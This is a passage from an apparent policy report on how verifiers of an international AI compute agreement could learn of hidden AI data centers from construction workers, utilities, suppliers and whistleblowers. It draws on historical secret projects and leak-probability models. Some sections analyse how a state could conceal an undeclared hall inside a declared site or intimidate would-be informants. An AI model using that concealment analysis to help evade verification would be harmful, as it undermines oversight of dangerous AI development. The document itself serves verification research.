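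Most local people wrongly thought the bunker was for the president. Robert Conte, the hotel's historian, told Smithsonian magazine that nobody imagined a shelter for 1,100 people. The contractor's count of 110 urinals could have corrected them, since that is one for every ten of the bunker's 1,100 beds and far too many for a president and a few aides. According to KUNC's *The secret bunker Congress never used* (2011), Conte also noticed that most of the many bathrooms were for men, which fitted the Congress of the time. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* says the hotel's two new auditoriums had 440 and 133 seats, enough for the House of Representatives and the Senate, but that it is doubtful anyone who counted the seats would have guessed why. Any guest could have counted them, but only someone already wondering where Congress would go would have understood what the numbers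 meant.

The bunker stayed out of the newspapers until May 1992, when the Washington Post published Ted Gup's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reported that congressional leaders then called it a closely guarded secret, but a retired teacher in White Sulphur Springs said everyone in town had known. Gup told American Heritage that his main sources came from inside the government's planning for nuclear war. So the builders understood most of the secret 30 years before the public did, and the cover worked because they kept what they knew among themselves. No public evidence shows whether Soviet intelligence had heard the same rumours.

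### Steel tubes for Baghdad

In the late 1980s Iraq tried to build a giant gun in an effort called Project Babylon. It bought the barrel sections from British steel companies through SRC, a firm run by the gun designer Gerald Bull. Iraq used a large petrochemical project as a front for buying parts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

One supplier became suspicious before it had made anything. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* reprints parts of a later inquiry by the judge Sir Richard Scott, including a security service note dated July 5, 1988. SRC had asked a firm for two steel tubes 605 mm across, one 6 metres long and the other 12, but would not name the customer or explain what the tubes were for. The firm therefore reported the approach to defence intelligence. Bill Weir, a scientific officer at the Ministry of Defence, judged from the specifications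 alone that the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels. He considered a nuclear use possible but unlikely.

A cover story could not change the dimensions of the two gun tubes, because a gun made to the wrong dimensions would not work. The same applies to equipment for a hidden cluster. A buyer can tell a transformer factory that the order is for a steelworks, but still has to specify the capacity the cluster needs, in megavolt-amperes.

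The failure came after the warnings. Rex Bayliss of the steel firm Walter Somers and Hal Miller, a member of Parliament, also took their concerns to the government in June 1988. The trade department made no written record of what they said and decided that the tubes did not need an export licence. Its licensing staff therefore could not connect the Walter Somers order with a similar one at Sheffield Forgemasters. Scott found that the intelligence services knew of the gun project by September 1989 at the latest. Customs officers did not seize the last tubes until April 1990, some 22 months after the first warning. They found eight in crates labelled as parts for a petrochemical project in Baghdad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supergun never was*.

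SRC had split the work between companies, so neither could see the whole gun. But the government had heard from one company and had export enquiries from both, so it could have connected the two orders. The case is better evidence that officials can fail to use a worker's report than that a cover story can prevent one. It also favours a verifier, because the suppliers were in a country that wanted to stop the exports and had a department they could call.

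### Two halls near Natanz

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. In December, its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) said that Iran had presented the site as a project to stop the spread of deserts, and named two construction companies that had worked there. The two main halls each covered nearly 2.5 hectares and lay about 8 metres underground, beneath 2.5 metres of concrete.

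The group said the site would produce nuclear fuel, but Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* says that Iran designed the two main underground halls to hold 50,000 centrifuges. On the group's figures for floor area, that is about one square metre per machine. A concrete worker who believed the desert story could therefore have helped an analyst who knew the plant's real purpose to estimate its capacity from the floor area.

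Nobody has shown that the group's information came from such a worker. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher on nuclear weapons, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American intelligence had watched the digging and had information about Iran's purchases. In his account, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates around mid-2002, and someone leaked the story to the opposition group, which got the details wrong. The group's word is also weak evidence for the desert cover story. The group had a political interest in damaging the Iranian government, and it later claimed that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan. No public evidence of that purchase has appeared.

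Iran acknowledged the Natanz site in February 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Natanz*. By then, outsiders had established its location, size and purpose in three separate steps. Satellite pictures showed the holes, and analysts worked out the nuclear purpose partly from purchasing records. In December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial images to publicly identify the site as a probable centrifuge plant. A builder's account would have been most useful before that identification, when the pictures showed that something large was being built but not what would go inside.

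### Code names and shell companies

Ordinary data center developers hide a good deal too. For the NBC News investigation *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, Kainz (2025) reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 US states. In most, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal what they learn, and had dealt with apparent shell companies, which can conceal the real developer. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres but would not name himself, the buyer or the type of development, and asked the farmer to sign an NDA first. The farmer refused, but 18 of the 20 owners approached in the county signed contracts to sell.

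A survey by Virginia sociologist Eric Bonds found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that Meta made everyone in the talks over its Hyperion data center in Louisiana sign its own version. In Minnesota, Meta worked through a front company called Jimnist LLC, and a representative used the email alias "Ken Confidential". The city of Rosemount rezoned the land without saying publicly that the project was a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

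Much of the information came out anyway.

| Project | What officials withheld | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County, Kentucky | The company | A power cooperative's records showed a request for a 2.2 GW data center load |
| Project Blue, Arizona | The company | A local outlet got hold of a county memo naming Amazon Web Services |
| Project Loon, Minnesota | The purpose and the company | Reporters used public records to show that it was a data center |
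| Projects Lightning and Pixel, Louisiana | The whole proposal | Residents heard rumours months before the state announced a 300 MW first phase |
| Project Bigfoot, Minnesota | The purpose and the company | Meta's name stayed secret for more than a year, until Meta revealed it |

The Kentucky record is the most relevant to a verifier because it gave the size of the load, enough for about 25 reference clusters in their Blackwell version, though it did not name the customer. The utility had to include that number in its plans because it had to strengthen the grid to carry the load. The Minnesota House of Representatives later identified the company behind Project Loon as Google and gave the building's planned size as 1.8 million square feet. Records requests like the ones in Minnesota would fail in a closed state. Most of these leaks also came from paperwork before any construction crew had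 arrived, so they are good evidence that planners and utilities learn a project's size early but little evidence of what electricians or pipefitters learn.

NDAs may discourage workers from talking, but they do not change what workers know. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of 105 data labellers and content moderators approached in Colombia declined an interview, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Organisers blamed NDAs for the refusals. The article argues for limiting such agreements. The workers it covers use computers, so the refusal rate among construction workers could be quite different.

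Routine secrecy makes a hidden project look normal, at least early on. The value of a clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if a hidden cluster exists than if it does not. Suppose every hidden project used NDAs and 25 of 31 ordinary ones did too. The ratio would be 31/25, or 1.24, so learning about an NDA should hardly change a verifier's mind. If only one ordinary project in five used them, the ratio would be 5.

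American practice is moving slowly in that direction. On March 18, 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. GeekWire reports that the company will keep them for private land purchases and still protect its designs. By August, more than a dozen states had considered bans or limits, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Pennsylvania's governor banned the agreements in August for the agencies he oversees, and New Jersey's Senate passed a ban in October, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reports. Minnesota's Senate rejected a ban in 2025 on a 32–32 tie.

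Some of these rules would not cover a site the size of the reference cluster. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) covers data centers that can use 100 MW or more, so it would apply to the H100 version at 169 MW but not to the Blackwell version at 86 MW. American state laws would affect a foreign government's hidden project only indirectly, by changing what looks normal in the industry.

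The timing of secrecy is a better guide than secrecy itself, because developers mostly want to keep a project quiet while they are buying land and negotiating taxes. Meta and Applied Digital, the company behind the Louisiana project, both identified themselves long before their sites were finished. An unnamed customer is therefore ordinary at the planning stage. A building with tens of megawatts of cooling that still has no acknowledged owner when the racks arrive is much harder to explain, and the chiller technicians and installers working there would know that nobody had told them who owned it.

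### An undeclared hall on a declared site

A state would need much less of a cover story if it put the hidden cluster on a site it had already declared. Everyone would know that the site was a data center and who owned it, and the state would have to lie only about how much hardware was there. The best check on an installer's report is to look for the address in the register, and this check would fail because the address would already be listed.

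There is no known public case of an undeclared AI hall on such a site. The nearest parallel is an allegation made about Natanz after the site was exposed. In *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003), the National Council of Resistance of Iran said that a small building for testing centrifuge equipment stood among storage warehouses and looked like one of them from above. It predicted that Iran would lock the building during an inspection, but that experts who got inside would recognise its purpose even if the equipment had been removed. If the allegation was right, a worker who had installed wiring or ventilation in the buildings could have told inspectors which one to enter.

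To see what workers could still notice at a data center, suppose a state declares a site with 2,000 Blackwell racks and adds the reference cluster's 560 racks in an undeclared hall.

| | Declared site | With the undeclared hall |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 2,000 | 2,560 |
| Truckloads of racks | 167 | 214 |
| IT load | 257 MW | 329 MW |
| Chillers running at full load, 1.8 MW each | 143 | 183 |
| Facility power | 309 MW | 395 MW |
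| Accelerators needing repair each year, at 9% | 13,000 | 16,600 |

Every total is 28% too high, but most workers never see one. A driver who brings a few of the extra loads sees another delivery to a busy site. A pipefitter who counts too many chillers may assume that the extras are spares or that the operator plans to expand.

Even the electricity bill could look right. If the whole site averaged 80% of its rated maximum, it would use 316 MW, only 2% more than the declared maximum of 309 MW. That is 28% more than the 247 MW the declared halls would be using, but a billing clerk would notice the difference only by comparing the bill with that figure. The verifier would therefore need meter readings for each declared hall, as well as the clerk's figure for the whole site.

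The operator might blame the difference on inefficient cooling. The declared servers would be drawing 206 MW, so a site total of 316 MW would imply an overhead factor of 1.54 instead of 1.2. That would be believable for an old air-cooled data center but odd for a new liquid-cooled one. A controls engineer could test this explanation by checking the cooling water, because inefficient fans and compressors use more electricity but add little to the heat that the water carries away from the servers. If the engineer calculated from the water's flow and temperature that it was removing 263 MW of server heat instead of the expected 206 MW, the site would have to contain other servers.

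| Worker | Innocent explanation | What would still not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving or spare-parts clerk | Replacements and upgrades | More racks or repairs than the declared halls could need |
| Rack installer | One more hall on a large site | A hall or serial number missing from the register |
| Chiller technician | Spares or planned expansion | Too many chillers running at once |
| Controls engineer | Unusually busy servers | More heat than the declared servers could produce |
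| Site electrician | Supply for offices or storage | A feed of tens of megawatts to a building with no declared racks |

These mismatches become proportionally smaller as the declared site grows. If a verifier can't distinguish differences of less than 10% from normal variation, the Blackwell version of the reference cluster would go unnoticed at any site above about 860 MW. The Vera Rubin version, at 43 to 59 MW, would go unnoticed at sites above about 430 to 590 MW. Totals would therefore be of little use at a campus like Abilene, planned at 1.2 GW. The verifier would need to hear from someone who had worked in the extra hall, and would need a register that listed each hall separately to see that this one was missing.

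On a rented commercial site, the landlord's engineers would know how much power each tenant had reserved. They could report a tenant with an unexplained 70 MW reservation without knowing what its machines did.

### Where divided work breaks down

Keeping crews separate makes a verifier's job harder, but it doesn't remove the evidence. Suppose the state gives each of five halls its own crew and forbids the crews to mix. If each worker the verifier hears from is equally likely to come from any hall, it would take 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 11 workers on average, to hear about every hall. If the crews mixed freely, one or two workers might be enough.

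Some jobs are also hard to divide. The relay engineer works from the load of the whole site, and the controls engineer has to balance water between halls. Fire-alarm technicians need drawings of every building, and guards know which crews go through which gates. A state can give these jobs to people it trusts, but it can't give them a false total without risking an overload or an overheated hall. Tucson had a milder version of this problem with Project Blue, where, according to Kainz, county officials were under an NDA, so leaders of the city whose utilities would have had to supply the site learned about the project late.

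Testing also brings separate crews together. For decades, about a dozen government employees maintained the Greenbrier bunker while posing as a television repair company. But for trial runs they brought in up to 50 hotel staff and perhaps another 100 outside specialists for 12 to 16 hours at a time, according to American Heritage. A cluster's builders also have to bring crews together when they run all the halls at full load before handover.

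Workers who return to a site repeatedly can notice things they would miss on a single visit. Conte, who joined the Greenbrier in 1978, wondered why a three-storey wing had taken three years to build, and why the television repairers were contractors when the hotel's electricians and plumbers were employees. A chiller technician who services a declared site twice a year might notice that a building described as storage now had its own cooling pipes.

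Workers also learn from each other and from neighbours. In Mason County, a family that had signed a contract to sell its land asked to be released after neighbours said the buyer wanted to build a data center. Construction crews share canteens, lodgings and rides to work, so an electrician who knows the power supply may hear about the racks from an installer. These conversations can give one witness a much fuller picture, but they can also spread mistakes. Most people in White Sulphur Springs thought the bunker was for the president, so a verifier who interviewed 20 residents would have heard the same wrong answer from nearly all of them. If asked how many urinals the bunker had, the contractor who installed them would have been more useful than the other 19.

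## Whether workers would speak and how a verifier could hear them

What workers know can reach a verifier in several ways. A worker can blow the whistle on a site or answer questions in an interview that the agreement provides for. An intelligence service can recruit a worker as a source or debrief a former worker at length about what they saw. Workers and their employers can also reveal a site by accident in a photograph, a CV or a job advert.

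| Route | Outside workers it suits best | Cooperation needed from the suspected state | How that state could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | People who can travel or send messages freely, such as suppliers' staff and visiting engineers | None to send a message; a great deal for legal protection | Watch phones, threaten prison, punish relatives |
| Agreed interviews | Specialists with a known employer, such as grid engineers and chiller technicians | Consent, and an honest list of staff | Leave people off the list or coach them |
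| Recruitment and debriefing | Foreign contractors, migrants who have gone home, former soldiers | None | Vet workers, ban travel, hunt for spies |
| Careless traces | Large crews of short-term workers, and the firms that hire them | None | Ban phones, censor adverts, hire privately |

### What a whistleblower would be promised

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly protects contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as employees, along with their relatives and close associates. Whistleblowers could report undeclared data centers, among other violations. States would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Non-disclosure agreements would not bind anyone making a report, and a state that punished a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

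The same protection applies to someone who reports to another member state instead of the agreement's own technical body. A Chinese electrician could therefore legally tell an American official about a secret substation, and an American electrician could tell a Chinese official. Either government might see this as legal cover for spying. The draft sets no reward for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say states could pay them, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

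Workers would most need these promises in a state that is hiding a cluster, but such a state has already broken the agreement and has little reason to respect the ban on retaliation. Each state would also run its own reporting channel, linked to the international one, and few workers would trust a channel run by the government they were reporting.

Scher and colleagues still rate whistleblower programs as very useful for finding clusters in another country, at every size down to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and interviews as only somewhat useful. For a government searching its own territory, they mostly reverse the two ratings. The ratings are judgements, and part of the reasoning behind them applies poorly to outside workers. It assumes that states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, so some people inside a secret project would share it. That is plausible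 for an engineer who trains models, but a roofer may never learn that the building has anything to do with AI.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include contractors and local residents among possible whistleblowers. They warn that a state could physically or digitally stop people from contacting a verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews to get around this.

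### Interviews with people whose workplace is secret

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed plan for such interviews. Encrypted messages don't protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state controls. They therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer one could not expose a whistleblower. The state and the verifier would agree on a narrow set of questions beforehand, and employees could tell their own government if the verifier pressed them for anything else.

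During the visit, an employee could also check the employer's declarations on a computer. A representative of each side would supervise, but neither would see the screen. The verifier would only need to ask a chiller technician whether the declared register of sites omitted any computing hall the technician had worked in. Even a technician who believed a cover story could answer correctly, and the answer would reveal no trade secrets.

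However, a hidden cluster has no declared staff to send. The verifier would have to call in people from firms that might have worked there, such as utilities and cooling contractors. Baker and colleagues accept that suppliers with around 100,000 employees, such as the chipmaker TSMC, have too many people to see them all, and suggest limiting visits mainly to the most relevant ones.

Interviewing a sample of specialists could be enough to learn of a hidden cluster. Suppose a country has 5,000 engineers who can commission liquid cooling, and 50 of them worked on the cluster. A random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. One interviewer holding 24 twenty-minute meetings a day could see all 300 in under three weeks. But if only one in ten of those 50 would admit knowing about the site, the chance of hearing about it would drop to 26%. If the state kept all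 50 off the list used for sampling, the chance would be zero. The verifier could guard against this by drawing up its own list from trade licences and equipment makers' training records.

Labourers are harder to reach this way. If the average builder stays with a contractor for four months, a verifier who called in that contractor's staff once a year would miss about two-thirds of its builders. Many builders work for a subcontractor of a subcontractor and may not appear on any list the verifier receives. Migrants may depend on their employer for a visa and housing, and may not share a language with the interviewer. The schemes cover such workers in principle, but their procedures are mostly written for people with stable jobs and identifiable employers.

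The newest list of methods is aimed even more at the laboratory. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives eight ways to detect or discourage covert projects:

- whistleblowing
- intelligence gathering on known suspects
- intelligence gathering to find unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants
- public orders from leaders to comply
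- lie detection
- sting operations

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough for a verifier to track, but nobody could keep a similar list of everyone who can weld a pipe. The interview method has a precedent that fits outside workers better. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview the staff of a facility they visit, who could include its electricians, but the inspectors have to know about the facility first.

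Public orders from leaders could also reach builders. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If a president announced that helping to hide AI chips was a serious crime, even under orders, a site foreman would have a reason to ask questions. A leader hiding a cluster could make the same announcement for show, but some builders might take it seriously.

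Sting operations suit chip sellers, whom an undercover buyer could approach. Scher and colleagues think stings would help mainly at home, because running one in another country would violate that country's sovereignty.

The proposals differ on lie detection. Scher would sponsor research into it and use even unreliable results as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Today's polygraph seems a poor tool for questioning a frightened pipefitter, since fear of the state may look much like fear of being caught in a lie.

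### Recruiting workers and questioning those who have left

Intelligence services don't need the suspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of through its own work. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones.

The easiest people to question are those who have already left the state's control, as Project Wringer's German prisoners had. If a Gulf state built a cluster with South Asian labour, it would send most of the builders home afterwards, and a foreign service could question them there with much less risk to them. The workers who are hardest to protect on site through a whistleblower scheme might therefore be among the easiest to debrief later. But China's builders are mostly migrants from its own countryside, so they remain under the same government when they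 go home. A foreign service would have to look for the few who emigrate or work abroad.

Recruiting someone still on the site is far more dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. After losses like that, an intelligence service would probably save its remaining sources for ministries and weapons programmes rather than risk one to find out how many chillers a site has.

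### Photographs, CVs and job adverts

People can reveal a secret site without meaning to. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the fitness app Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found that American soldiers in Europe had typed details of nuclear weapon vaults into public flashcard apps while studying for their duties. Builders are usually less careful than these people, who were under military discipline.

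A hidden cluster might leave a trace as small as one line on a technician's CV about commissioning 48 chillers of 1.8 MW each in a named province, which is enough to roughly estimate the IT load. An advert for 200 pipefitters, with lodging provided and no employer named, would show roughly where and when a large cooling plant was being installed. Either trace would give a verifier a region to search and perhaps a person to approach, though neither would show that the site was undeclared.

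A state can ban phones on the site, censor adverts and hire through the army. These measures are much easier to apply to 40 rack installers than to 2,000 builders who spend their evenings in a nearby town. A contractor who cannot advertise will also find it harder to hire workers in scarce trades.

### The odds that somebody talks

The best-known attempt to calculate the chance of a leak was meant for conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long scientists could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. The model gives each of N people the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, whatever the others do. Over t years the expected number of leaks is about pNt, so:

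chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Grimes generally uses p = 4.09 in a million. For 3,000 workers over two years, pNt is 0.00000409 × 3,000 × 2, or about 0.025, and the chance of a leak is about 2%. If p were a hundred times higher, pNt would be 2.45 and the chance 91%. About one worker in 120,000 exposes the site within two years at the low rate, and about one in 1,200 at the high rate. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for pipefitters, so the model cannot show whether a leak is likely.

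The paper's exact formula gives 76% instead of 91% in the second case, because it caps expected leaks at one a year. Under that cap, a secret shared by a million people would have about a 14% chance of lasting two years, however talkative they were. The simpler formula avoids this problem and gives almost the same answer when leaks are rare.

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to cure it; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p that fits.

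| Exposed secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million people per year | Chance of a leak from 3,000 workers in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 77% |

Grimes deliberately used high headcounts. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff, though far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 had known, p would be a hundred times higher. High headcounts suit his argument that even very discreet conspirators would fail, but they make the 2% a poor forecast for a cluster.

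Using only exposed secrets biases the estimate in the other direction, making p too high, because it leaves out those that never leaked. Suppose that for every exposed secret, nine others of the same size and age stayed hidden. The chance of exposure in that time would then be 10% instead of 50%, and p would be nearly seven times lower. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

China's plant 816 suggests that p can be lower than any of the three cases implies. The 60,000 soldiers who worked on it apparently kept it out of public view for 26 years after the government abandoned it. If all of them had lived through those years, the chance of exposure would have been over 99% even at the lowest p. Some of the soldiers will have died, and foreign intelligence may have known about the plant all along. But a rate taken from American whistleblowers, who could go to newspapers,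 may still be far too high for a closed state.

The number of people who know also changes during construction. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes an error in how the original equations handled this. The chance of a leak should be calculated from the total person-years of knowledge. If the number who know rises steadily from zero to 3,000 over two years, the total is 3,000 person-years instead of 6,000, and the chance of a leak is about 1% at the low rate and 71% at the high one. That chance keeps rising after the builders leave, since they still remember the site. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected model with essentially the same p, so the figure still depends on those three American cases.

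Using military builders further lowers the chance that someone talks. If troops with strong technical trades did enough of the work that the H100 version of the reference cluster needed only 170 to 340 civilians, the chance that any of them talked within two years would be 13% to 24%, even at the high rate.

A leak can be ignored or never reach the verifier, but the model also treats any leak as the end of the secret. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems with the FBI's forensic tests, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors before anyone acted. If a worker building a hidden cluster tells a cousin about the huge cooling plant, the verifier still learns nothing.

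### Reasons to stay silent

The people who exposed the three American secrets understood what was wrong and thought it mattered. An outside worker may do neither. A rack technician may not know that an international limit exists, or may assume that someone has registered the hall. Even a technician who knows the rule may see it as the government's business, or may agree with the government that the country needs the cluster.

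A worker will report a site to a verifier only if they recognise it as a violation, want to report it, know a safe way to do so, and are willing to take the risk. Suppose 20% would recognise it, 20% of those would want to report it, half of those would know a safe way, and 5% of those would take the risk. One worker in a thousand would then report, and among 3,000 workers the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If threats cut the share willing to take the risk from 5% to 0.5%, that chance would fall to 26%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a state can concentrate on frightening the few who would otherwise speak instead of trying to win every worker's loyalty.

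Workers who speak risk prison, and in China spying for a foreign power can carry the death penalty. A worker willing to take that risk alone may not want a parent or child to share it. Scher and the draft treaty both extend asylum to families for this reason, but the family has to get out of the country first. A driver who regularly crosses a border might manage that, but a substation engineer whose passport is held by the state probably could not.

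Some workers would have reasons to talk that are unrelated to AI, such as unpaid wages, an injury on the site or a lost pension. A verifier could reach more of them by publicising the register and explaining in plain language what an undeclared hall looks like, both through trade groups and in migrants' home countries. It would also need staff who act on what they hear. Britain's government, for example, did little with the early warnings about Iraq's supergun.

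### Money for tips about smuggled chips

The United States has been considering rewards for people who report illegal chip exports. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) in April 2025. It would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. In July, a Senate panel separately asked the department to plan such a programme with strict protection for whistleblowers' identities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

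The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a law firm page on whistleblower.law, described the Senate's bill as still pending in the House in June. The programme therefore had no results to judge by then.

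Under the bill, a person whose original information led to a penalty would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. On a $10 million penalty, that is $1 million to $3 million, or decades of pay for most warehouse workers. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, predicts that the programme will pay for itself.

The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. IAPS credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, and Scher says it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' cash. This record is good evidence that large rewards can bring in useful reports from inside companies, but weaker evidence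 about freight handlers, who see less and may not recognise a violation.

Supporters of the bill argue that the government has few other ways to learn of violations. Lawfare, a national security law publication, cites the chips that TSMC made for Huawei. That violation came to light only after TechInsights, an outside research firm, examined a Huawei chip and concluded that TSMC had apparently made it. By then, millions of chips had reached China. Factory or sales staff might have noticed sooner, but only if they knew who the real customer was.

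Offering workers a share of penalties would not work for a hidden cluster, because the offender is a government that will not pay a fine, so a verifier would have to promise a fixed sum. At the rack price in the smuggling cases, the Blackwell version of the reference cluster would contain about $1.7 billion of racks, and a $10 million reward would be about 0.6% of that. The verifier can easily afford this, but the worker could be killed before collecting the reward and may have to leave home permanently to spend it.

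### Protecting the source and the accused

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, gave photographs of it to the Sunday Times in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, kidnapped him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. He had already left the country when he spoke, and his name was public. A worker who stays anonymous is safer, but only if many other people could have supplied the same information.

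The most precise information is often the most dangerous for a worker to pass on. If only 11 people installed a site's Vera Rubin racks, a report giving the exact number of racks narrows the source to those 11, whereas a report of a large substation could have come from any of the 3,000 builders who knew about it. A verifier can protect the source by requesting a satellite picture of the address, or finding other evidence, and presenting only that to the suspected state. Visits of equal length also help protect the source, provided that hundreds of people make them.

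The draft treaty tells the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. A tip about a site in China could therefore reach the Chinese government, and even without a name, the details might be enough to identify the person who sent it. Unless the rules exempted such reports from this sharing, a worker in either country would be safer going to the other government, though that is the option most likely to look like spying.

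Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to report sites that don't exist. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently. This discourages lies but delays payment, perhaps for years, while an honest worker is already in danger. The verifier could offer protection early, based on a credible account, and pay after it confirms the site.

False reports would use up inspections too. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and its executive council has to approve each by consensus. If a reward scheme produced 100 plausible tips about one country in a year, at least 80 would go without an inspection. A state with a hidden cluster might send in false tips itself to use up the quota. The United States and China might not need to, because they would be the council's first members and either could presumably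 veto an inspection on its own territory.

Innocent people could suffer much worse than an unnecessary inspection. The draft lets states that have "credible evidence" of a superintelligence project sabotage it or, as a last resort, attack it militarily. A false report of a cluster at a factory could therefore endanger the people who work there. A government could also use a hunt for secret chips as an excuse to search its critics' offices. Scher warns that governments could use verification for political repression if it lacks safeguards, but considers whistleblower schemes among the methods least open to such misuse.

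## Testing the accounts and combining them into an estimate

Because some tips will be false and inspections are scarce, a verifier has to test each account before acting on it, then work out what the accounts imply together. A sensible order is:

1. Write down what the witness saw separately from what the witness heard or concluded.
2. Check that the witness had access to the site, and when.
3. Check that the quantities are physically consistent.
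4. Look for confirmation from someone with a different source.
5. Estimate the size of the cluster.
6. Estimate its location.
7. Decide whether to ask for an inspection.

Size comes fairly late because a verifier who settles on a number early may start to favour the accounts that fit it.

### Four accounts of one site

Suppose a verifier hears about the same undeclared site from two freight workers, a utility engineer, a pipefitter and an installer. The case is invented, but the quantities come from the earlier examples.

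| Witness | Saw | Heard or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Freight workers | 300 crated racks, about 1.6 tonnes each | The buyer was a telephone company |
| Utility engineer | Two 100 MVA transformers, with relays set so that one can carry the whole site | The site was a steelworks |
| Pipefitter | 48 chillers, each rated at 1.8 MW of heat | The foreman said one in five was spare; the owner was a bank |
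| Installer | Blackwell part numbers on the racks in one hall | The army would use the machines |

The verifier can set aside most of the right-hand column, since the witnesses disagree about the owner and may all have heard cover stories. The exception is the foreman's remark about spare chillers, which lowers the cooling estimate from 86 MW to 69 MW. It is hearsay, so the verifier should look for a commissioning technician who can confirm it.

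A pay slip, a site badge or a correct description of the canteen can show that someone worked at a site. The dates each account covers matter just as much. If the freight workers' count ended in March, the pipefitter left in April and the installer arrived in May, the accounts fit together, but none of them covers what the hall contains in December.

Skipping these checks can have serious consequences. In 2000 and 2001, German intelligence questioned an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used the story at the United Nations in February 2003 to argue that Iraq was a threat. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that Iraq had dismissed the engineer in 1995, around the time he said the work began. Satellite pictures also showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks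 took, but analysts had attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

In the invented case, the physical check compares racks, power and heat. A Blackwell rack and its share of the network need about 0.13 MW, so 300 of them need 39 MW. The chillers could remove 69 MW, and the transformers could support an IT load of up to 79 MW. These figures are compatible if the hall is half full or if more racks came by another route. An account of 600 Blackwell racks cooled by ten such chillers would fail the check, because the racks would give off more than four times as much heat as the chillers could remove.

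The verifier should ask each witness how they know each fact, to find out whether two accounts are independent. The pipefitter, for example, may have learned about the transformers from an electrician who shared the same lodgings. Shared mistakes also suggest that accounts are not independent. If the pipefitter and the utility engineer both give the site the same wrong name, one of them probably heard about it from the other.

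### How large the cluster is

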